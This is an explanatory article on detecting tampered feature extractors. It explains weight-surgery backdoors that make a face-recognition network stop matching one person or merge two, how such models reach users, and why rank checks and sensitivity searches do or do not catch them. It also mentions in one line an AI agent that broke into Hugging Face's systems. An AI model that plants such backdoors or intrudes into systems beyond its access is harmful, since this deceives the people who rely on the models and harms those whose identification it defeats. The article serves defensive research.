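# Detecting tampered feature extractors by comparing the embeddings of similar inputs

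## What a feature extractor does and what tampering changes

A feature extractor, or encoder, is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding or feature vector. Developers train the network to give similar inputs embeddings that are close together and dissimilar inputs embeddings that are far apart. Other software then works from the embeddings instead of the original inputs.

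A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it err on inputs chosen by whoever made the change. In a feature extractor, the error is a wrong distance between embeddings, so that two photographs of one person are far apart or photographs of two strangers are close together. A defender can therefore look for tampering by giving the network inputs whose similarity is already known and checking whether the distances between their embeddings match. How well this works depends heavily on what counts as similar and which inputs the defender has.

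### From pixels to a match

The version of FaceNet, a face-recognition network, that Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir tested in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) takes in a colour image of 160 by 160 pixels, or 76,800 numbers, and returns 512. To decide whether two images show the same person, a program computes both embeddings, y₁ and y₂, and then the cosine of the angle between them as seen from the origin:

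cos(y₁, y₂) = (y₁ · y₂) / (‖y₁‖ ‖y₂‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. If the angle is below a fixed threshold, the program counts the pair as a match. The lengths of the vectors do not affect the result. Some systems, including FaceNet, scale each vector to length one and use the squared distance between them, which equals 2(1 − cos) and so ranks pairs in the same order as the angle.

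Suppose an extractor gives two photographs of Anna the embeddings (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), and a photograph of Ben the embedding (−2, 2, 1). Each vector has length 3. The dot product of Anna's two embeddings is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89, and the angle between them is about 27 degrees. The dot product of Anna's first embedding and Ben's is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the angle is 90 degrees. With a threshold of 45 degrees, Anna's two photographs match each other, but her first photograph does not match Ben's.

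The geometry is much the same in 512 dimensions. Zehavi and colleagues describe each person's images as a narrow cone of vectors pointing out from the origin, and a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of cones that are almost perpendicular to one another. Some angles between images of the same person are larger than some angles between images of different people, so any threshold produces a few mistakes even in a clean model.

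### One extractor, many uses

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia et al., 2025) describes two forms of face matching. Authentication compares a new face with one stored embedding, as at a passport gate, while identification compares it with a gallery of stored embeddings. The people a system is used on are generally not in its training data, so both forms depend on the extractor producing useful embeddings for people it was not trained on.

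Image search works in the same way. The program stores an embedding for every picture in a collection and returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A developer can also build a small classifier by running a few labelled images through the extractor and training one extra layer on the embeddings. If a text encoder was trained alongside the image encoder, the developer doesn't need labelled images. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) gives the example of traffic signs, where the program encodes a sentence for each kind of sign, such as "A photo of a stop sign", and picks the sentence whose embedding has the largest cosine similarity with the image's.

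A fault in the extractor carries over to all of these. The last case has no trained classifier to inspect, as Feng, Tao and colleagues point out in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), so a defender has to examine the encoder itself.

### Divergence, collapse and local sensitivity

Suppose someone alters the extractor so that Anna's second photograph gets the embedding (−1, 2, 2). Its cosine with her first photograph drops to 4/9, the angle grows to 64 degrees, and the two photographs no longer match. This is divergence, where similar inputs get embeddings that are far apart. Suppose instead that Ben's photograph gets the embedding (1, 2, 2). Its cosine with Anna's first photograph becomes 8/9, and the two people match. This is collapse, where dissimilar inputs get embeddings that are close together.

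Zehavi and colleagues produced both effects by altering a face model's last layer. In what they call a shattered class, one person's images no longer match one another, which could hide that person from airport cameras. Merged classes are two people whose images match each other, which could let one travel on the other's passport. Both attacks work on ordinary photographs. Other backdoors need a trigger, a pattern added to the input, which can make the embeddings of different images nearly identical. Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by averaging the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. Adding the trigger raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99 in a tampered encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

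Local sensitivity puts a number on how sharply embeddings move. For an extractor f and two inputs x and x′ it is the change in the embedding divided by the change in the input:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

A high ratio of embedding change to input change means that a small edit has moved the embedding far, so near neighbours have diverged. Collapse can leave the ratio low, because a large change in the input barely changes the embedding, so a search for high sensitivity may miss two merged classes. A small trigger patch can cause both effects. It moves the embedding of a ship picture far from its original position, to the same place as the embeddings of all other pictures with the patch.

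### How a tampered extractor reaches its user

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that most users rely on third-party encoders of uncertain origin because training one is so expensive. Jia and colleagues consider two possible attackers: a provider who plants a backdoor before releasing the encoder, and an outsider who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. Zehavi and colleagues describe how the outsider could plausibly explain the changes. Developers often fine-tune a public model, or train it further for a narrower task, and they often retrain only the last layers. An attacker who has edited the last layer can therefore upload the result as a fine-tuned version.

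A customer who outsources training also gives the contractor an opportunity to tamper with the model. An attacker can instead poison the training data without ever touching the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the closing account of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes how large image collections are spread across many web domains, some of which expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can serve altered images to the next developer who downloads the collection. Insiders have access from the start. Attackers also target model repositories. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) traces how an AI agent broke into that company, which hosts millions of public models, and moved through its systems.

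There is little evidence that anyone has used these routes to spread altered weights. Reese and colleagues ran their programme's detectors on models from public repositories, found no coordinated attack, and wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not yet appearing in the wild. In November, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Their malicious code was in the template that formats a user's prompts and in bytes appended after the weights, not in the weights themselves. The only publicly known tampered extractors are laboratory demonstrations, though others may have gone unnoticed because the tampering is hard to see.

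### Why accuracy tests and file hashes miss it

Developers usually measure an extractor's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled images. A backdoor may affect none of those images. In most of Zehavi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05%, or fewer than five correct answers on a benchmark of 10,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues found that classifiers built on their tampered encoders lost at most 1% accuracy in most cases. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes an earlier attack that made a network recognise anyone in a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A benchmark in which nobody wears those sunglasses will not reveal the attack. A handful of photographs would expose a backdoor if the defender knew which person or sunglasses to try, so the difficulty is in finding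 them.

A file hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and it shows whether a download is identical to a trusted original. Often there is no such original. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so comparing hashes with the parent model can't distinguish an honest fine-tuned copy from a tampered one that an attacker passes off as fine-tuned. If the provider planted the backdoor, the download still matches the published hash. If the training data was poisoned, no clean version ever existed. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still recommends provenance and integrity checks against edits made after training, and these checks are exact and take little computation when a trusted original exists.

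### What "similar inputs" can mean

Two images can be similar because their pixels are nearly equal, say with no colour value differing by more than 2 on a scale of 255. This kind of similarity is the easiest to define and search for, but it provides the least conclusive evidence of tampering. Clean networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, calculated changes that cause large errors, so very different embeddings for nearly equal images do not prove tampering.

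Edited copies of one image are similar in another sense. A crop or a blur can change almost every pixel but leave the subject recognizable. Many encoders are trained on this kind of similarity. SimCLR, which Jia and colleagues use as their example, makes two edited copies of each image in a batch, then raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of copies of the same image and lowers it between those of different images. It is therefore more surprising when a clean encoder gives two edited copies very different embeddings, at least for the kinds of edit used in its training.

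Face recognition needs something stronger, namely that different images of the same thing match across changes of age, pose and lighting. Zehavi and colleagues define a shattered class at this level. Draw two photographs of the target at random, and the tampered model should declare a match with a probability near zero; draw pairs from everyone else, and the rate of matches should stay where it was. An extractor might keep a portrait and its blurred copy together and still separate two portraits taken ten years apart, so a test on edited copies cannot rule out a shattered class. Such a test is far cheaper to run, however. A program can make thousands of edited copies from one unlabelled image, whereas somebody has to know that two separate photographs show the same person. (Text has rough counterparts: a changed letter, a reworded sentence, two sentences on one subject.)

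### What a check examines, and with which data

Some checks judge a whole model, usually before deployment. The scanner that Feng and colleagues built, for example, takes an encoder and labels it "clean" or "tampered". Such a check has to find inputs that expose the fault, or infer it from other signs. Other checks judge one input at a time while the system runs. *BackdoorIDS* assumes a defender who has only the encoder and the incoming image. Checking single inputs doesn't require guessing what the attacker will use, since the attacker supplies it, but it delays every query and leaves the tampered model in service.

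Three collections of data matter to either kind. The first is the training data, which the user of a downloaded model seldom has. Feng and colleagues note that a defender who held the whole training set could simply train a clean encoder on it. The second is the reference set, which the defender uses to run or calibrate the check. It may be a small sample of the training data or pictures from elsewhere. The third is the inputs the extractor receives in use, which may resemble neither of the others. Training-data coverage is how well the training data, or a reference set drawn from them, represent those inputs. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data do not represent.

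If a defender sets a limit on normal divergence using studio portraits and then applies it to street-camera footage, the check may raise false alarms, because the embeddings of blurred faces can scatter widely even in a clean model. If the portraits don't include the one person whom the tampering affects, the check will find no sign of the tampering.

### Recall, false alarms and rare targets

Recall is the share of tampered models, or of affected inputs, that a check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models or inputs that it flags. Changing the threshold to raise recall usually raises the false-positive rate too. The chance that a given alarm is real depends on both rates and on how common tampered models or affected inputs are.

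*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a detector, applied to a model that retrieves images and text, that flagged 1,386 of 1,500 affected inputs (92.4% recall) with a false-positive rate of 9.93%. The detector uses the model's internal activations, but the same arithmetic applies to any check. On a test with equal numbers of clean and affected inputs, about nine in ten alarms would be real. If a system instead handled 100,000 inputs a day and ten were affected, the detector would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag 9,929 clean inputs. If recall stayed the same, which is a generous assumption, lowering the false-positive rate would change the day's alarms as follows.

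| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Affected inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.93% | 9,929 | about 9 | 1 in 1,076 |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 9 | 1 in 109 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 9 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 9 | 1 in 2 |

Whole-model checks face the same problem when someone applies them to an entire repository. Düzgün's count of five malicious models in 3.27 million is one in about 655,000. If altered weights were equally rare, a check with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag nearly 33,000 clean repositories to find five tampered ones. A check may also flag real weaknesses that no attacker caused. Reese and colleagues found that clean training can leave exploitable weaknesses, for instance when a model learns to associate cows with grass. False alarms are less of a problem for a company that vets a dozen clean encoders before choosing one.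 At a rate of 1%, and if the errors are independent, it has about an 11% chance of getting any false alarms.

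## A face-recognition model altered to stop matching one person

Zehavi and colleagues produced their shattered and merged classes with a method they call weight surgery. The attacker rewrites the last layer of a trained face-recognition network with one formula, without retraining the network or using photographs of anyone except the targets. The edit is so simple that, as is rare for a backdoor, one can calculate which embeddings move and how far, and therefore what a comparison of embeddings could detect.

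*Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (Dumford and Scheirer, 2018) describes an earlier attack that makes a face-recognition network accept an attacker's undisguised face. The method alters weights in chosen layers, then selects altered networks whose error rates on legitimate users and other impostors have stayed the same. Zehavi and colleagues object that this search takes a long time, may not find a good solution and needs photographs of other people. The method also changes layers that legitimate fine-tuning usually leaves unchanged, which could expose the attacker.

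### Removing one direction

FaceNet's last layer is linear. It multiplies the numbers that arrive from the earlier layers by a matrix of weights, W, and the product is the embedding. (A normalization step follows, but in a finished network it only rescales and shifts each coordinate, so the same edit can cover it.) The attacker runs the target's photographs through the network and averages their embeddings to get x, the central direction of the target's cone. Then the attacker replaces W with PW, where

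P = I − x xᵀ / ‖x‖²

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Multiplying by P subtracts from each embedding the part that points along x and keeps the rest. This operation is a projection.

Zehavi and colleagues explain the effect with a globe on which the target's embeddings form a tight cluster around the north pole. The globe is then flattened onto the plane of the equator. Two points close to the pole, on opposite sides of it, lie in almost the same direction from the globe's centre before the flattening and in opposite directions after it. A tight cluster near the equator stays tight.

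For example, let x be the first axis of a three-dimensional space, and let two photographs of the target have the embeddings (0.87, 0.5, 0) and (0.87, 0, 0.5). Each embedding has length 1 and lies 30 degrees from x. Their cosine is about 0.75, so they are about 41 degrees apart and match under a threshold of 45 degrees. The projection sets the first coordinate to zero, leaving (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). These are 90 degrees apart, so the photographs no longer match.

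The example assumes that the two remainders are perpendicular, which should be roughly true for real photographs. Because x is the average of the target's embeddings, the remainders average to zero once x is removed, at least for the photographs the attacker used. They therefore can't all point the same way, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions, most pairs of vectors with no common direction are close to perpendicular. Some pairs will still match, such as two photographs taken seconds apart, because they share more than the target's average face.

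Everyone else has little to lose along x. In 512 dimensions, a vector of length 1 in a random direction typically has a component along x of about 1/√512, or 0.044. If two embeddings of length 1 have cosine c and components a and b along x, their cosine after the projection is

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For the target's two photographs, a and b are both 0.87, so ab cancels c and their new cosine is zero. Suppose two photographs of a bystander also start with a cosine of 0.75, but their components along x are both 0.044. Their new cosine is 0.7495, and the angle between them grows by 0.04 of a degree. For a close lookalike whose cone is centred 60 degrees from the target's, the components would be about 0.43, and the angle would grow from 41 to 46 degrees. With the same threshold, the lookalike's two photographs would stop matching too.

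A search for diverging inputs that tests only slightly edited copies of one photograph may also find little sign of this backdoor, even if the photograph shows the target. The projection halves the length of vectors 30 degrees from x, so it can at most double a small angle between them. If the embeddings of a photograph and a slightly blurred copy start 2 degrees apart, they end no more than about 4 degrees apart and still match. In a narrower cone the angle can grow more, nearly sixfold at 10 degrees from x, but embeddings that start close enough together still match.

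### Merging two people

To merge two people, the attacker removes a different direction, the difference between the centres of their two cones after each centre is scaled to length one. This deletes the feature that best distinguishes the two people. In the earlier example, Anna's first photograph had the embedding (2, 1, 2) and Ben's had (−2, 2, 1), which are at right angles. Their difference is (4, −1, 1). Removing the part of each embedding that lies along this difference leaves (0, 1.5, 1.5) for both, so the two photographs now match perfectly. Anna's second photograph, (2, 2, 1), is then 32 degrees from both, so it matches Ben's photograph and still matches Anna's first.

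Whether a merger works depends more on the match threshold than whether a shattering does. A merger shortens the part that a person's embeddings share but leaves the variation between photographs about the same, so the cone widens. If two people's cones are at right angles before the merger, with the same 30-degree spread as before, a photograph of one and a photograph of the other will be about 53 degrees apart afterward. They would match at a threshold of 60 degrees but not at 45. Photographs of a shattered person typically end up near 90 degrees apart, beyond any threshold a working system would use.

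### What the attacker has to know

Weight surgery assumes an attacker who has the network's weights but doesn't know the matching threshold, which photographs are in the system's archive, or who else is in it. The attacker also can't wear a disguise or alter the camera's image. Under these conditions, a shattered class can keep the target from matching an archive of wanted people. It also breaks the links between sightings that a network of cameras would use to follow an unnamed target through a city.

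The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023), in *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems*, called it "a weird attack", since the attacker already has access to the system's internals, but thought the result important because "we have no idea how those weights work". The need for access matters less with a public model, because anyone can alter a copy and the attacker only has to get other people to download it. A reader replying to Schneier proposed another attacker with the right access, an intelligence agency that wants to keep its undercover officers out of police searches. The attacker doesn't need to understand the weights and only has to see which way the target's embeddings point.

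Zehavi and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could make the change in a device's hardware, either by aiming a laser at the chip or by using Row Hammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. With Row Hammer, the file on disk could stay unchanged, so its hash would still match the published one.

### How well it worked

Zehavi and colleagues attacked a public version of FaceNet that comes with two sets of weights, one trained on the face dataset VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace. They measured accuracy on two benchmarks. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, arranged into 3,000 pairs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. SLLFW uses the same photographs, but its mismatched pairs show people who look alike. Humans score about 92% on SLLFW.

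The targets came from a third collection, Pins Face Recognition. For each attack, the researchers computed x from nine-tenths of the target's photographs and kept the rest for testing. An attack's success rate is the share of pairs of these held-out photographs that the altered network declares to show different people. Each setting had 100 attacks, ten on each of ten splits of the benchmark, and each attack started from the clean network and had a randomly chosen target. For each split, the researchers set the matching threshold on nine parts of the benchmark and measured accuracy on the tenth. The 2023 version of the paper gives these averages:

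| Benchmark | Training photographs | Shattering success | Accuracy before the attack | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | VGGFace2 | 97.38% | 99.35% | −0.02 |
| LFW | CASIA-WebFace | 97.68% | 98.30% | +0.03 |
| SLLFW | VGGFace2 | 99.33% | 94.85% | −0.16 |
| SLLFW | CASIA-WebFace | 99.42% | 92.75% | −0.07 |

The 2024 revision reports success rates of 97.4% to 99.5%. The largest change in accuracy, 0.16 percentage points, is about ten pairs out of 6,000, and the change in the first row is about one pair. Success is probably higher on SLLFW because telling lookalikes apart requires a stricter threshold, which also rejects more of the target's scattered photographs.

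With a success rate of 97.4%, a wanted person could still be matched. If each comparison were independent, ten sightings checked against one archive photograph would give a 23% chance of at least one match. The true figure depends on the photographs, since the pairs that still match are likely to have similar poses and lighting.

Zehavi and colleagues also tested the attack on the ten celebrities with the most photographs in the Pins collection, whom the network should recognize easily. The attack's success rate ranged from 96.97% for Logan Lerman to 98.29% for Margot Robbie, and accuracy on LFW never fell by more than 0.10 points. So the attack doesn't depend on picking someone the network already recognizes poorly.

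Merging was less reliable, as expected from the geometry. The first version of the paper used pairs of celebrities who differ in sex, skin colour or age. The altered network matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson in 91.51% of comparisons, and Barack Obama with Elon Musk in 86.18%. In the revision, merging success ranges from 67.5% to 94.8%. Even at the lowest rate, an impostor would get through about two times in three, and more often if able to retry. Accuracy on other people again hardly changed, falling by at most 0.05 points in the first version.

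### Several backdoors in one network

An attacker who installs a backdoor by retraining risks erasing earlier backdoors, because networks tend to lose old behaviour as they learn new behaviour. Weight surgery largely avoids this. A second attacker doesn't need to know about the first, and can compute a new direction x and remove it as they would from a clean network.

When Zehavi and colleagues shattered all ten celebrities in one network, every success rate stayed above 96%, and none changed by more than 0.91 points. Accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, a loss of about 29 pairs in 6,000. This drop was larger than any single backdoor caused, but a developer could easily attribute it to fine-tuning. Merging four pairs of people in one network lowered accuracy by 0.16 points.

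The damage does eventually add up as more people are targeted. Removing two directions also removes every combination of them, so the cones also widen for people whose embeddings lie near some mixture of the targets' embeddings. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) measured this damage in *WIP*, where they also developed a check that compares the last layer with an earlier one. Accuracy on other people fell from 99.8% to 89.8% with 40 merged pairs, and by about 3 points with 40 shattered people. When the number of shattered people became very large, some of their photographs started to match again.

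An ordinary accuracy test could therefore expose someone who tried to hide a whole organization, though not someone who hides one person.

### Checking the rank of the weight matrix

A defender can detect the backdoor with ten photographs of the person it targets, since a clean network matches nearly all of the 45 possible pairs and the altered one matches about one. But the defender has to know whom to test. Zehavi and colleagues describe a check that doesn't require this, because it examines the weights instead of the embeddings.

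The check relies on the projection reducing the dimension of the outputs by one. For example, if a network has only three outputs and x is (1, 1, 1), removing that direction from the embedding (5, 2, 2) gives (2, −1, −1). None of the three coordinates is zero, so this vector looks normal on its own. But the coordinates now add up to zero for every input image, so the outputs fill only a plane instead of a three-dimensional space.

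A matrix's rank is the number of dimensions its outputs can fill. The last matrix of a clean FaceNet has 512 outputs and should have rank 512. One projection lowers the rank to 511, and ten projections in independent directions lower it to 502. A program finds the rank by computing the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along each of 512 perpendicular output directions. A singular value of zero, up to rounding error, means a direction is missing.

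The defender needs no photographs for this, because the direction is missing for every input. The result doesn't depend on how well the training data covers the target, who could be a film star or somebody with no photograph online. The computation is quick because it involves a single matrix.

A defender can't tell from the rank alone who the target is, or whether the attacker shattered one person or merged two. After a single shattering, the missing direction is the target's own average embedding, so a defender who also has the clean parent network could in principle search a gallery for a person whose embeddings in that network lie close to it. A low rank can also have an innocent cause, such as a developer deliberately compressing the embeddings, which the published record of the fine-tuning should mention.

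Zehavi and colleagues also built a variant of the attack that passes the rank check, so a full rank doesn't show that a network is untampered. A low rank is still good reason to reject a network of uncertain origin.

### Embeddings that fill only part of their space

Some clean networks are harder to attack in this way, although nobody designed them to be. Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that the embeddings of several leading face-recognition systems lie close to a lower-dimensional part of the space, varying a lot in some directions and hardly at all in the others. Weight surgery works less well on these systems.

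Crowding may be part of the reason. The argument that a bystander loses almost nothing along x depended on embeddings being spread across 512 dimensions. If the embeddings of different people effectively used only 32 dimensions, a typical component along x would be 0.18 instead of 0.044, and the bystander's two photographs in the earlier example would move apart by about 0.7 degrees instead of 0.04. One such shift is still small, but each further backdoor removes another of the few directions in use. Crowding might also help explain why Khan and colleagues saw accuracy fall by ten points after 40 mergers, which removed only 40 of FaceNet's 512 dimensions.

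Bowditch and colleagues call this a weak defence because the attacker can overcome it, and they propose a method for doing so. At best, the defence makes the attack work less often, and it doesn't alert the network's user to the attempt.

Uneven embeddings may even interfere with the rank check. If a clean network's embeddings barely vary in some directions, some singular values of its last matrix may be very small but not zero. A defender who counted every small value as a missing direction would then flag clean networks. The cutoff therefore has to be close to the computer's rounding error, and it would be sensible to test it first on several networks known to be clean.

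## Searching for similar images whose embeddings lie far apart

The most direct way to look for divergence is to give a network many pairs of similar images and see whether any pair gets embeddings that are unusually far apart. A defender could do this in four steps:

1. Choose pairs of similar images, such as photographs and slightly edited copies of them.
2. Compute both embeddings of each pair, scale them to length one, and divide the distance between them by the distance between the images. The result is the pair's local sensitivity.
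3. Run the same pairs through several trusted networks and note the largest local sensitivity that any of them reaches.
4. Look at the pairs on which the suspect network exceeds that value. If several of them show the same person or pattern, test more images of it.

The check compares the largest values instead of averages because a backdoor may affect very few inputs. If tampering doubled the local sensitivity for one of the 5,749 people in the LFW benchmark, the average across all of them would rise by less than 0.02%. Dividing by the distance between the images only makes sense when one image is a small edit of the other. Two photographs of one person can differ in their pixels as much as photographs of strangers, so for such pairs the defender would compare the angle between the embeddings directly.

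The first version of the weight-surgery paper, from January 2023, has no section on detection and doesn't discuss this check, though two remarks come close. Zehavi and colleagues define a backdoor as something nobody should notice when evaluating the network on random samples of its normal inputs. They also point out that a cautious user could compare the weights with the original network's and find that only the last layer differs, as it would after ordinary fine-tuning, which would give the user "a false sense of security". We have to work from the geometry to predict what a search for diverging pairs would find in their network.

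### What the check would see in the altered face network

Weight surgery removes one direction, x, from every embedding. Take an embedding y of length 1 at an angle φ from x. Its component along x has length cos φ, and the part that survives the removal has length sin φ. Now suppose that a small edit to the photograph moves y sideways by a distance δ, at right angles to both x and y. The removal leaves this movement as it was, but the embedding itself is now shorter. When the program scales the embedding back to length one, the movement grows to

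δ / sin φ

The alteration therefore magnifies small sideways changes by 1/sin φ, which is 2 at 30 degrees, 11 at 5 degrees and 57 at 1 degree. For example, an edit that moves the embedding from (0.87, 0.5, 0) to (0.87, 0.5, 0.01) turns it by 0.57 degrees. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.01), which are 1.15 degrees apart. Movement straight towards or away from x doesn't affect the final direction. But an embedding of length one in 512 dimensions can move in 511 independent directions, and only one of them leads towards x, so the alteration magnifies the effect of nearly every small edit.

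If the target's photographs lie about 30 degrees from x, the local sensitivity measured by the check would double. For a bystander whose embedding has a component of 0.044 along x, it would increase by a factor of only 1.001. Whether a doubling stands out depends on how much local sensitivity varies between photographs in clean networks, and a dark or blurred photograph could plausibly differ from a sharp one by more than a factor of two.

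Much larger values exist close to x, but hardly any photographs fall there. Each photograph differs from the person's average face in pose, lighting and expression, and these differences are almost never all small at once. Suppose the target's photographs typically lie 30 degrees from x and vary in only 20 independent directions, with a normal distribution in each. About one photograph in ten trillion would then lie within 5 degrees of x.

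Merging two people leaves a weaker signal. The removed direction is the difference between the centres of their cones. If the cones are at right angles, a photograph 30 degrees from the centre of its cone is typically about 52 degrees from the removed direction, where the magnification is only 1.3.

All of these figures depend on the scaling in step 2. A defender who used the raw embeddings would see no increase, because subtracting the part of a difference that lies along x cannot make the difference longer.

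### How much there is to search

A defender who doesn't know the target has no reason to look in one direction before another. Suppose the defender could produce embeddings that point in random directions, all equally likely. The chance that one of them lies within an angle φ of x is the share of the sphere's surface within that angle:

∫₀^φ sin⁵¹⁰θ dθ / ∫₀^π sin⁵¹⁰θ dθ ≈ sin⁵¹¹φ / (√(2π · 512) · cos φ)

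At 30 degrees, sin φ is one half, so the top of the fraction on the right is one half multiplied by itself 511 times, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴. The bottom is about 49, which gives a share of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁶. The share falls much faster than the magnification rises:

| Angle from the removed direction | Magnification of small changes | Share of the sphere within that angle |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.2 | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ |
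| 30° | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁶ |
| 10° | 5.8 | 5 × 10⁻³⁹¹ |
| 5° | 11 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ |
| 1° | 57 | 7 × 10⁻⁹⁰¹ |

A program that had tried a billion directions every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷, and the chance that any of them came within 30 degrees of x would be about 10⁻¹²⁹.

However, Bowditch and colleagues found that the embeddings of real faces don't spread evenly over the sphere. If the embeddings effectively used only 32 dimensions, the share within 30 degrees would be about one in 26 billion. A search of that size would take a lot of computation but is possible, provided the defender can find an image for each direction.

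Finding similar images whose embeddings lie far apart is the harder part, because a defender can choose an image's pixels but can't directly choose its embedding. Each of FaceNet's 76,800 input numbers has 256 possible values, so there are about 10¹⁸⁴⁹⁵³ possible images. Almost all of them are noise, so a program that filled in pixels at random would practically never produce a face, let alone the target's. There are also too many images near a single photograph to list, since about 10⁵³⁶⁸¹ differ from it by no more than 2 in every colour value.

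These numbers rule out blind sampling but not every method. The rank check needs no search, but it works only if the last layer is linear. A whole network isn't linear, so a defender who suspects tampering in the earlier layers has no equally simple check.

### Why the largest sensitivity is hard to compute

The largest local sensitivity over all possible pairs of inputs is the network's Lipschitz constant. A defender who could calculate it would not need to search. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, even for a two-layer network. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems whose running time stays manageable as the problems grow, and most researchers believe none exists.

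The difficulty comes from the number of ways a network's neurons can be on or off. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron is in effect either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network is just a matrix (plus a constant), and its local sensitivity is at most that matrix's largest singular value. But a layer of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns. A program can check every pattern for 20 neurons, about a million, but not for 100 neurons, about 10³⁰. Scaman and Virmaux showed that a fast method for finding the worst pattern would also solve a known NP-hard problem, maximizing a certain quadratic formula over the points of a high-dimensional cube.

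Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, by Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), shows that approximating the constant is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. Under a standard complexity assumption, checking the network's linear pieces one at a time is also close to the best possible method. The number of pieces can grow as fast as n^((ℓ−1)d), for ℓ layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs. With three layers and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, the formula gives 10⁸ for two inputs and 10⁴⁰ for ten. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about estimates that come with a guarantee. These theorems concern the worst case, so a particular network could be easy to analyze, but a defender can't count on that, especially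 if an attacker built the network.

A program can easily compute an upper bound by multiplying together the largest singular value of each layer. This bound is usually far too high, because it assumes that the change one layer stretches most comes out in exactly the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux compared the bound with several searches, including simulated annealing, a random search that gradually stops accepting worse points. Two of their networks had only two inputs, so they could use a fine grid to find nearly the true value. A third network was trained to recognize handwritten digits.

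| Network | Largest value at the stored data | Simulated annealing | Grid search | Product of the layers' bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two inputs | 4.36 | 4.55 | 6.56 | 33 |
| 10 layers, two inputs | 10.04 | 5.77 | 17.1 | 19,248 |
| 10 layers, handwritten digits | 38.26 | 107.8 | not feasible | 4.5 million |

In the second row, the bound is more than a thousand times the value found with the grid. A refined method lowered the bound to 2,463. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the simple bound was 36 million and the refined one was 5.5 million. A backdoor could multiply a few sensitivities by 2, or even by 57, and easily stay below bounds this loose.

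### Stored images, random noise and gradients

The searches left to a defender can find some high values but may miss the highest. The simplest is to compare pairs of photographs in a stored collection. The network embeds each photograph only once, and the 13,233 photographs in LFW give about 88 million pairs to compare. But the collection has to include the target. Zehavi and colleagues removed everyone who appears in LFW from their pool of targets, so a defender who searched only LFW would have found none of the people they shattered. The table above shows a similar limit for a network with just two inputs. In the ten-layer network, the 15,000 stored data points gave only 59% of the value that the grid found.

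Adding random noise to each photograph produces new, similar images, but it tends to understate local sensitivity. If the embedding responds mainly to one particular combination of the 76,800 input values, a random change typically has only 1/√76,800 of its length, or about 1/277, along that combination. This matters less in the altered face network, because the magnification applies to almost every small movement of the embedding. A little noise on a photograph of the target would reveal the doubling, but noise on a photograph of someone else won't turn it into a photograph of the target.

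Gradient search is much more efficient. The program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the distance between the two embeddings, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the distance, and repeats. The search has to use the distance after a small but finite edit. Scaman and Virmaux note that gradients don't help maximize a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant directly, because the slope is constant within each linear piece and jumps between pieces.

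However, the gradient is a poor guide to a shattered person. Magnification is 1.00 at 90 degrees from the removed direction, 1.02 at 80 degrees and 1.06 at 70 degrees. A search that starts from a stranger's photograph therefore gets almost no signal about which way to go until it is close to the target's face, and until then it will increase the distance in other ways.

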